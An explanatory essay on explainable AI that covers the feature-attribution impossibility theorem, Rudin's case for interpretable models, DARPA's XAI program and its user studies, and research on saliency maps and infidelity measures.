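Feature attribution methods give each input a number for its contribution to the output. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, final version 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that a popular family of these methods can fail completely to show how the output changes when an input changes slightly, which users often want to know.

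The theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a set of comparison inputs, called the baseline $\mu$:

$$\sum_j \Phi(f, \mu, x)_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu} f(X)$$

A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a widely used method that uses a rule from game theory to divide the credit for a prediction among the inputs.

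Completeness causes trouble even with a single input, because the attribution must then equal the output minus the baseline output. Here are two made-up models that score loan applicants by income, with zero income as the baseline:

| Income | 0 | 4 | 5 (the applicant) | 6 | Attribution at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from model A | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Score from model B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

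Income has an attribution of 1 in both models, but a small raise would help the applicant under model A and hurt them under model B. Nobody could tell this from the attribution.

The theorem generalizes this. A user wants to know which of two behaviors the model has near $x$, such as rising or falling. Specificity is the chance of recognizing the first behavior when the model has it, and sensitivity is the chance of recognizing the second, each taken over the least favorable model. For any way of deciding from a complete and linear attribution,

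$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip scores 0.5 on both and so does just as well. The theorem has two conditions:

- The input can vary continuously around $x$, and the baseline includes values outside the small range the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include functions with either behavior near $x$ and a simple piecewise linear shape elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size with ReLU units meet this condition, but linear models don't, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly.

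The theorem concerns the least favorable model, so explanation methods might do better on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether the methods could tell if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but no method did on images.

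This is a serious result against two popular methods, but it doesn't show that every post-hoc explanation fails. The same paper proves that the plain gradient can be used to determine perfectly whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change in an input. For larger changes, it recommends defining the question and then running the model many times, as the bank did with the $1,000 of debt. The theorem also doesn't cover Grad-CAM, whose values don't have to add up to the output.

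### DARPA's graph

Rudin blames the popularity of explained black boxes on a belief that models people can understand must be less accurate. As an example, she reprints a DARPA graph of accuracy against explainability that shows deep learning as accurate but hard to explain and decision trees as the reverse. She objects that no data produced the graph, that its axes have no units, and that it would be unfair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. The graph also implies a fixed dataset, whereas analysts normally study their results and improve the data. When Rudin helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on fixed data. Being able to interpret the results and reprocess the data brought significant improvements, and the most accurate models were sparse.

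Rudin is right that the graph isn't evidence, but DARPA did not present it as a measurement. She attributes it to the call for proposals, but it isn't among the six captioned figures there. The graph appears in Gunning's slides from the day after the call, with the explainability axis labeled "notional", and Gunning and Aha also described it as notional in 2019.

DARPA also made the claim behind the graph in words, so the graph's label doesn't excuse it. Gunning's office wrote in its call for proposals that there "is an inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. By 2019 Gunning and Aha had softened this to "there seems to be". Rudin's position is closer to DARPA's than her word "myth" suggests, because she denies only that the trade-off is necessary and allows that some applications might need a black box, though she had not encountered one.

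In its call for proposals, DARPA cited Rudin's Bayesian Rule Lists as an example of interpretable models, though it warned that the performance of such techniques might be "less than optimal". Her paper lists DARPA among its funders.

### Three rules against COMPAS

For evidence that simple models can compete, Rudin offers a model that predicts arrest within two years if any of these rules applies:

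1. The person is male and aged 18 to 20.
2. The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses.
3. The person has more than three prior offenses.

Otherwise it predicts no arrest. An algorithm called CORELS found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida, by solving

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \left( \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f \text{ misclassifies case } i] + \lambda \cdot \text{size}(f) \right)$$

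where $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of possible rule lists, $n$ the number of training cases, and size the number of rules. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the algorithm would add a rule only if the rule cut the error rate by at least one percentage point. Such problems are hard to solve in general, but CORELS found the best list for this dataset in under a minute. On the Broward County data, the three rules and COMPAS had similar rates of both correct and incorrect predictions.

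This is strong evidence that courts don't need a secret formula with more than 130 factors. It is weaker evidence about the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, because COMPAS is not a complicated machine-learning model. Rudin points out that experts designed it by hand and that it would be interpretable if its owner published it. Two studies she cites are more relevant, because they found that standard machine-learning methods predicted recidivism about as well as interpretable ones.

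### The FICO credit challenge

In 2018 the Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO) held a credit-scoring contest. It released about 10,000 applications for home equity loans, with 23 features each, and asked for explainable predictions of which borrowers would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. According to Rudin, the contest's instructions were to build a black box and then explain it. Her team built an interpretable model instead and won the FICO Recognition Award.

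Their model sorts the features into meaningful groups, adds up points within each group, and combines the group scores into a risk of default. Chen and colleagues show the points for an outside agency's risk estimate, where a higher number means a safer borrower:

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Estimate below 64 | +0.782 |
| Estimate below 71 | +0.748 |
| Estimate below 76 | +0.595 |
| Estimate below 81 | +0.768 |
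| Any estimate on file | −1.094 |

An applicant with an estimate of 33 meets every condition and gets 1.799 points. One with an estimate of 78 meets only the last two and gets −0.326. Since the first four numbers can't be negative, a better estimate can never raise the predicted risk.

Rudin reports that interpretable models and explained black boxes performed equally well on the FICO data. However, the data suited interpretable models. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), the team's account of its entry, notes that each of the 23 features was itself interpretable. Rudin makes her strongest claims about data like this, where people have already defined meaningful features.

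Reading a model's weights also doesn't guarantee the right conclusions about the world. Suppose one input is a signal plus noise and a second input is the noise alone. A linear model best recovers the signal by subtracting the second from the first, so the second gets a large weight even though it is unrelated to the signal. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients all assign importance to such variables. A person reading the weights of an interpretable linear model could make the same mistake.

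### Do accurate interpretable models exist everywhere?

Rudin gives a general reason to expect that accurate interpretable models exist. When data are limited, many different models are often about equally accurate. She calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains one that people can understand.

Crook and colleagues answer that nobody has shown that the set is usually large, or that a large set contains a simple model. Even where one exists, finding it may take too long. A very large decision tree is also hard to follow, as Lipton had noted. They add that researchers spent decades designing features by hand for images and language, and that deep networks that learned their own features then outperformed the hand-designed ones.

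They propose adding development time as a third factor. With more time, a team may improve both accuracy and explainability, but with fixed time it may have to choose between them. They also say that a fair comparison would give people who reverse-engineer a black box as much time as people who build an interpretable model. Rudin agrees that interpretable models take more effort but argues that high stakes justify that effort.

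Having many equally good models creates a problem for explanations too. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete all at once, because equally good models may rely on different inputs. Rudin acknowledges a related instability in interpretable models, where a small change to the data can produce a completely different model that is just as accurate. Each model would still accurately show how it makes its own predictions, but neither would be the single correct account of the data.

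For images, Rudin offers a network that compares parts of a photograph with learned examples, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow, and adds up the similarities to predict the species. Its accuracy is close to that of the original networks. The final sum is easy to follow, but everything before it is an ordinary deep network, and a user can't follow how it computes the similarity between two bird heads.

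One of Rudin's policy proposals would require organizations that introduce a black box for high-stakes decisions to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The proposal doesn't depend on whether interpretable models can match black boxes in general, because it would replace DARPA's notional graph of the tradeoff between accuracy and explainability with measured accuracy in each case.

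In their 2021 retrospective, Gunning and colleagues defended the assumption of a trade-off as consistent with research results at the time. But they also reported evidence from the program that explainability can improve performance. They suggest that training a system to produce explanations gives it extra guidance, which helps it learn better representations, though they caution that this may not always hold. This evidence is consistent with Rudin's view that the trade-off isn't inevitable, but it doesn't support her remedy, because a network that learns more from producing explanations can still be a black box.

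### Steerling-8B

Crook and colleagues doubted that interpretable models could compete in some domains, including language. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to build competitive interpretable language models at Guide Labs, led by Julius Adebayo, who also led the 2018 randomization tests. Guide Labs builds interpretable models commercially, so it has a financial interest in showing that they sacrifice little performance.

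Its model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters. The company first built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and labeled over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text with them. It then placed a concept module between the main network and the output layer. The module writes the network's internal state $h$ as a sum of parts $h_k$, some for named concepts and the rest for whatever those concepts miss. The output layer is linear, so the score $\ell_y$ for each possible token $y$ splits exactly:

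$$\ell_y = h^\top W_y = \sum_k h_k^\top W_y$$

where $W_y$ holds the output layer's weights for $y$. A user can read off how much each concept added to the score, and can strengthen or suppress a concept to change the output.

To measure how the module affected performance, the team trained models with and without it across a thousandfold range of compute. The module lowered performance by a small amount that did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The trade-off therefore exists here but is small, at least up to 8 billion parameters.

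Steerling-8B is still far from a model that a person can follow the way a judge could follow three rules. The concept module holds only 4% of the parameters. The exact sum faithfully shows how much each concept contributed to a token, but not why the network activated those concepts. The main network computes the activations, and it is a transformer, the same kind of opaque network that other language models use. Some of the score also passes through the parts without names.

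## How researchers in the program responded

The teams in DARPA's program mostly asked whether an explanation helped the user, rather than whether it matched the model, which was the question Rudin and Adebayo raised. The teams' response to the critics was largely indirect and must be inferred from what they measured and built.

### What the program measured

Gunning and Aha list five measures of an explanation's effectiveness. The last column considers whether a false explanation could do well on each:

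| Measure | What it records | Could a false explanation score well? |
|---|---|---|
| Goodness | Features of the explanation, checked against set criteria | Depends on the criteria |
| Satisfaction | The user's rating of its completeness, usefulness and accuracy | Yes |
| Mental model | Whether the user understands the system and can predict it in new situations | Only where it predicts the same behavior as the truth |
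| Task performance | The user's success at the task | Yes, if it happens to lead to good decisions |
| Appropriate trust | Whether the user knows when to rely on the system | Only if it still helps the user spot the system's errors |

None of these measures directly compares an explanation with the model's computation. Even "accuracy" is only the user's opinion, and the user usually can't see the model.

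Gunning and Aha say that measuring explainability automatically would be convenient, but that an explanation's effectiveness must be judged by how it aids people. Early AI systems provide some support for this view. They reasoned in logical steps and could print a trace of those steps, which is about as faithful as an explanation can be, but the traces fell short of what users needed.

User tests can also catch some false explanations. A persuasive false explanation may raise satisfaction, but a user who believes it should be worse at predicting the system. How much worse depends on the test cases. A user who believed the invented surrogate from Rudin's argument, which uses group instead of prior offenses, would still predict the model correctly for 900 of 1,000 people, so an evaluator who picked cases at random would probably conclude that the explanation worked. The user would get all of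 the other 100 wrong, but the evaluator would have to compare the explanation with the model first to know which people to test.

The Naval Research Laboratory's template for the first experiments had four conditions: the system with explanations, the same system without them, the system with partial explanations, and an ordinary system that can't produce explanations. Comparing them shows whether explanations help and which parts of them do. A condition with plausible but false explanations would have shown how much of the benefit came from the explanations being true, but the template didn't include one.

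### 12,700 participants

By the program's end, about 12,700 people had taken part in its user studies, according to Gunning and colleagues. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiment, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 worked alone, many of them through services such as Amazon Mechanical Turk.

The laboratory's evaluation team, led by Eric Vorm, developed an "explanation scoring system" to check the quality of these studies. It scored a study's design, including the task, choice of users, hypothesis, data collection and analysis. A study with a high score could give a credible answer about users, but the explanations it tested might still be unfaithful.

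DARPA had planned to test the teams on common problems, but decided that it would learn more from a variety of approaches and domains. As a result, nobody could rank the eleven teams' methods against each other.

The program's psychology team supplied much of the theory behind the measures. The team proposed that an explanation changes the user's mental model, which affects performance and eventually trust. DARPA had also asked for a computational version of this theory to check against the developers' results. Gunning and colleagues say this "proved to be a bridge too far", and the team produced descriptive models instead.

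### Oregon State's search for a better explanation

Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2021) describe a series of studies at Oregon State University in *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*. In the first, 124 people with no training in AI watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it controlled a tank and chose which of four quadrants to attack. The agent was trained by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error guided by rewards.

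The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One saw no explanations, one saw saliency maps, one saw bars showing the types of reward the agent expected, and one saw both. Participants tried to predict each of 14 decisions by the agent before seeing the decision and any explanation. At the end of the two-hour session, they described how the agent worked, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

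Only the group with both kinds of explanation wrote significantly better descriptions than the group with none. The reward bars helped people predict decisions more than the saliency maps did, but in every group success varied greatly from one decision to the next, and no group showed signs of improving. The study doesn't show whether the maps did little because they misrepresented the agent or because people couldn't use them. Testing the maps' faithfulness would have helped to distinguish the two.

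Dodge and colleagues suspected a third cause, that people struggle to form a coherent model of an AI that has no coherent model itself. So they built a new agent, for a game made with the StarCraft II editor, that learned to predict how the game would develop and chose its moves by searching a tree of possible futures. The team calls the full tree a sound and complete explanation of each decision. The tree shows which futures the agent compared and how it scored them, but not why the learned function that produces the scores scores one future higher than another. Still, the approach is close to Rudin's remedy, since the team built an agent that was easier to explain instead of looking for a better explanation of the old one.

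In a second study, 11 people saw explanations of the new agent and 11 saw explanations of an agent without a model of the game. The first group made 48 comments about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanations, compared with 20 in the second group. Ten people in the first group made at least one such comment, compared with five in the second. The result is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because the second group saw a tree only one step deep, which gave them less to comment on, and because the count included comments whether or not they were correct.

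Finally, the team changed how people used the explanations. It adapted the after-action review, a procedure the US Army devised in the 1970s. At each decision, the user says what should happen, watches what does happen, explains why, and records what they learned. The researchers gave two groups the same explanations of an agent with 10 known reasoning flaws, but only one group followed the procedure. That group reported an average of 13.2 problems, compared with 6.3 in the other. It also found significantly more of the real flaws, and a larger share of its reports were correct.

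This is a better test than satisfaction, because a false explanation would tend to lead people to look for flaws that don't exist. It also suggests that some disappointing results for explanations come from how people use them, which neither a randomization test nor a surrogate's accuracy would detect.

### An agent with no general rule to explain

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021), from the team led by Charles River Analytics, describes an agent that played Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers a board while dodging enemies. The agent looked skillful, sometimes moving toward an enemy and turning away at the last moment. The team wanted explanations such as "it went west to avoid the enemy, and would have carried on if the enemy had not been there".

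One group of researchers found that their method couldn't produce sensible explanations of a game-playing agent, because the agent didn't react consistently to altered situations. After a long search for bugs in the method, they began to suspect that the problem was in the agent. They removed enemies, marked parts of the board as already visited, and moved the player elsewhere, and each time the agent's score plummeted. The agent had memorized good moves for the situations it usually met and had no general rule for choosing between moves.

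Druce and colleagues call the model's actions "fundamentally unexplainable". That is too strong, since "it memorized this move" is an accurate explanation that a user would badly need. But the episode shows an advantage of explanations that come from experiments on a model. A saliency map would have highlighted something on every frame, and a viewer could easily have read a strategy into it.

The team then tested whether other training algorithms did better. In CoinRun, a game designed to be played in many variants, an algorithm called PPO trained on 10,000 variants handled 90% of new ones, while DQN, the algorithm behind the Amidar agent, handled 80%. In a pole-balancing task where starting positions varied much more than in training, PPO kept the pole up for the full 500 steps in 92% of tests, compared with 82% for DQN. All the algorithms performed poorly when the test environment differed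 even subtly from the training environment.

The team's causal model described what influenced an agent in terms people use, such as the number of enemies nearby, because experiments on pixels can mislead. If a vision system misses a pedestrian, people want to know whether brighter clothing would have helped, and changing pixels one by one doesn't answer that.

Even with an accurate causal model, the team still had to choose what to tell the user, because many different changes would usually have altered the decision. Druce and colleagues illustrate this with an example from philosophy. If a garden's flowers die, they would have lived had either the gardener or the Queen of England watered them, but people blame only the gardener. Nobody had a general way to automate that judgment, so a system could still give a true explanation that was the wrong one for the user.

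In the team's main user study, people defended a base in StarCraft II and could hand one of two groups of marines to an AI helper that was good in some situations and bad in others. They played alone, then with the helper, then with the helper after seeing explanations. Understanding and performance improved after the explanations, and the researchers found no evidence of significant improvement without them. The participants already had firm and often badly wrong ideas about game AI from their 50 to 100 hours of playing StarCraft II, so the explanations had to correct old beliefs as well as supply new ones.

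### Saliency maps of game-playing agents

David Jensen of the University of Massachusetts, a member of the same team who co-wrote the Charles River paper, also co-wrote a direct criticism of saliency maps, *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019). It is unclear whether DARPA's program paid for this work. The paper's acknowledgments credit Air Force contract FA8750-17-C-0120, but an award notice, AFCEA's *Charles River Analytics to Provide Artificial Intelligence*, gives the team's contract as FA8750-17-C-0118.

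Atrey and her coauthors first reviewed 11 papers on reinforcement learning and found 46 claims about agents that relied on saliency maps as evidence. Only three were backed by additional experimental evidence. Some couldn't be tested, such as the claim that an agent had seen a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

The researchers then tested three such claims by changing the state of the game instead of its pixels. One was the famous claim that agents playing Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, learn to aim at tunnels. People infer this because saliency maps often light up around a gap in the bricks. If the claim is right, the gap should stay bright wherever it is. But when the researchers moved the bricks sideways, the brightness changed, even when they moved the ball and paddle too.

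In Amidar, the maps highlighted the displayed score, which suggested that the agent might be using it to guide its route. The researchers tested this by freezing the score, making it count down, resetting it or replacing it with random numbers. The agent's results changed, and in some cases got much worse, but the brightness of the score on the map stayed about the same. The correlation between the change in results and the change in brightness ranged from 0.041 to 0.274.

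The third claim was that the agent watches nearby enemies. In a recorded game, the clearest sign of this was a correlation of −0.275 between one enemy's distance and its brightness. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations for all five enemies were between −0.063 and 0.039.

These results differ from the failures in the 2018 randomization tests. A map may correctly show how the output responds to blurred or altered pixels even when a person's explanation based on it is false. Atrey and colleagues therefore recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with experiments. One of the three kinds of map they examined came from a 2017 paper co-written by Jonathan Dodge and Alan Fern, who later co-wrote the Oregon State paper. The criticism therefore applied to a method that program researchers had helped develop.

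### Measuring infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed the kind of measure that the program's list lacked. Most of them worked at Carnegie Mellon, which had a team in the program. They thank DARPA for support but don't name the program, so this work too may have been separate from it.

Their measure treats an explanation as a prediction about what the model will do if the input changes:

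$$\text{INFD}(\Phi, f, x) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^\top \Phi(f, x) - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ is the input, and $\Phi$ is the explanation, which gives each feature of the input a number. $I$ is a change to the input, drawn at random from a set the evaluator chooses. The first term is the drop in output that the explanation predicts when $I$ is subtracted from the input, and the second is the actual drop. Infidelity is the average squared difference between them, so a perfect explanation scores zero.

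The two invented loan models from the discussion of the impossibility theorem show how it works. For the applicant with an income of 5, the attribution was 1 under both, or 0.2 per unit of income. (A negative drop is a rise.)

| Change tested | Predicted drop | Actual drop, model A | Actual drop, model B | Infidelity, A | Infidelity, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income falls by 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −1 | 0 | 1.44 |
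| Income falls by 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The infidelity of a given explanation depends on which changes to the input the evaluator tests. Testing a small change reveals that the explanation of model B is bad, but testing only a fall to zero does not. Yeh and colleagues prove that several well-known methods are each the best possible for some choice of changes. For example, the plain gradient is best for tiny changes to one input, and a version of SHAP is best for removing groups of inputs in certain proportions. Researchers who disagree about which method is faithful are therefore partly disagreeing about which changes matter.

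When square patches were removed from ImageNet photographs, Guided Backpropagation had an infidelity of 0.15, compared with 0.25 for the plain gradient. Binder's group later found the same reversal of the 2018 ranking with blurred patches. Yeh's own method scored 0.04, but it was designed to minimize infidelity.

They also ran a version of the 2018 test, randomizing only the last layer of a network. When they kept the signs of the values in the maps, the maps from before and after randomization had rank correlations of 0.10 to 0.18, so every method they tried passed. When they dropped the signs, the correlations rose to 0.57 to 0.62 for the gradient, Integrated Gradients and their smoothed versions, and to 0.28 for Yeh's method.

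Their most relevant experiment for DARPA's approach tested whether lower infidelity helps people. They trained two classifiers on pictures of birds and frogs with captions, one that relied on the picture and one that relied on the caption. Sixteen people then tried to tell from an explanation which of the two a classifier was using:

| Explanation | Infidelity | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
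| Smoothed gradient | 0.38 | 50% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Explanation with the lowest possible infidelity | 0.00 | 88% |

Guessing would give 50%, so only the last explanation helped much. The study was small, with 32 answers for each method, and the researchers had built that explanation around the exact question they asked, by measuring what happened when they removed the left or right half of the image. Still, faithfulness made an explanation more useful, as the critics would expect, and researchers could show this only by testing people, as DARPA had insisted.

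### Did Gunning or Turek answer the critics?

The two main published accounts of the program contain no direct reply to Lipton, Adebayo or Rudin. Gunning and Aha's article cites neither Lipton nor Adebayo, and cites Rudin only as a coauthor of the work on rule lists. When the article appeared, the randomization tests and Rudin's critique were less than a year old, but Lipton's paper had been out for three years. The main text of the 2021 retrospective, which Turek co-wrote, names none of the three.

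The retrospective addresses some of the critics' concerns. Besides its remarks on accuracy, it says that no universal solution exists because different users need different explanations, which is close to Lipton's complaint that people want interpretability for different reasons. It calls user studies the gold standard but says researchers still need well-established measures of effectiveness that developers can easily apply. It also lists work on objective criteria for the value of explanations among the program's approaches.

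Lipton's warning about plausible but misleading explanations gets less attention. The retrospective reports a Berkeley result, which it calls "intriguing", that users trusted a system more if it could take their advice as well as explain itself. It doesn't say whether the extra trust was justified.

### Methods before aims

Researchers in the wider field often test whether explanations are faithful but rarely test them on people, the reverse of the program's imbalance. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. The model agreed with the researchers on 88% of the 25 answers they checked. By the model's classification, 77% of the papers proposed a new method and 56% reported testing faithfulness, but only 11% included a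 user study and 11% formally defined what their explanations were meant to achieve.

The researchers also surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods. About 76% had found them at least moderately helpful, but 44% didn't know how to check an explanation's quality, and 24% had either not tested faithfulness or assumed it. More respondents had chosen a method because it was easy to use or well documented (53%) than because rigorous research supported it (29%). The favorable ratings are weak evidence that the explanations were good, because many respondents couldn't judge their quality and people who had good experiences may have been more likely to answer.

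Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that the field develops methods before settling what the methods are for and how to test them. They consider the objection that deep learning also advanced by trial and error, well ahead of theory. They answer that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, since anyone could see predictions getting more accurate, and that explainability has no such signal.

In the paper, Rudin and her co-authors still prefer interpretable models where they are feasible, but they accept that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available for many modern models, including language models. They consider faithfulness usually necessary but never enough by itself, since a correct explanation may be too coarse to act on. They also allow an exception where a user only needs to know whether to rely on a particular output.

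The paper proposes that researchers keep automated measures, but first check with real users that a better score predicts better performance at a specific task. Yeh's test with birds and frogs did this on a small scale. DARPA's program had enough participants to do it on a large scale, but its list of measures included no faithfulness score to compare with their performance.
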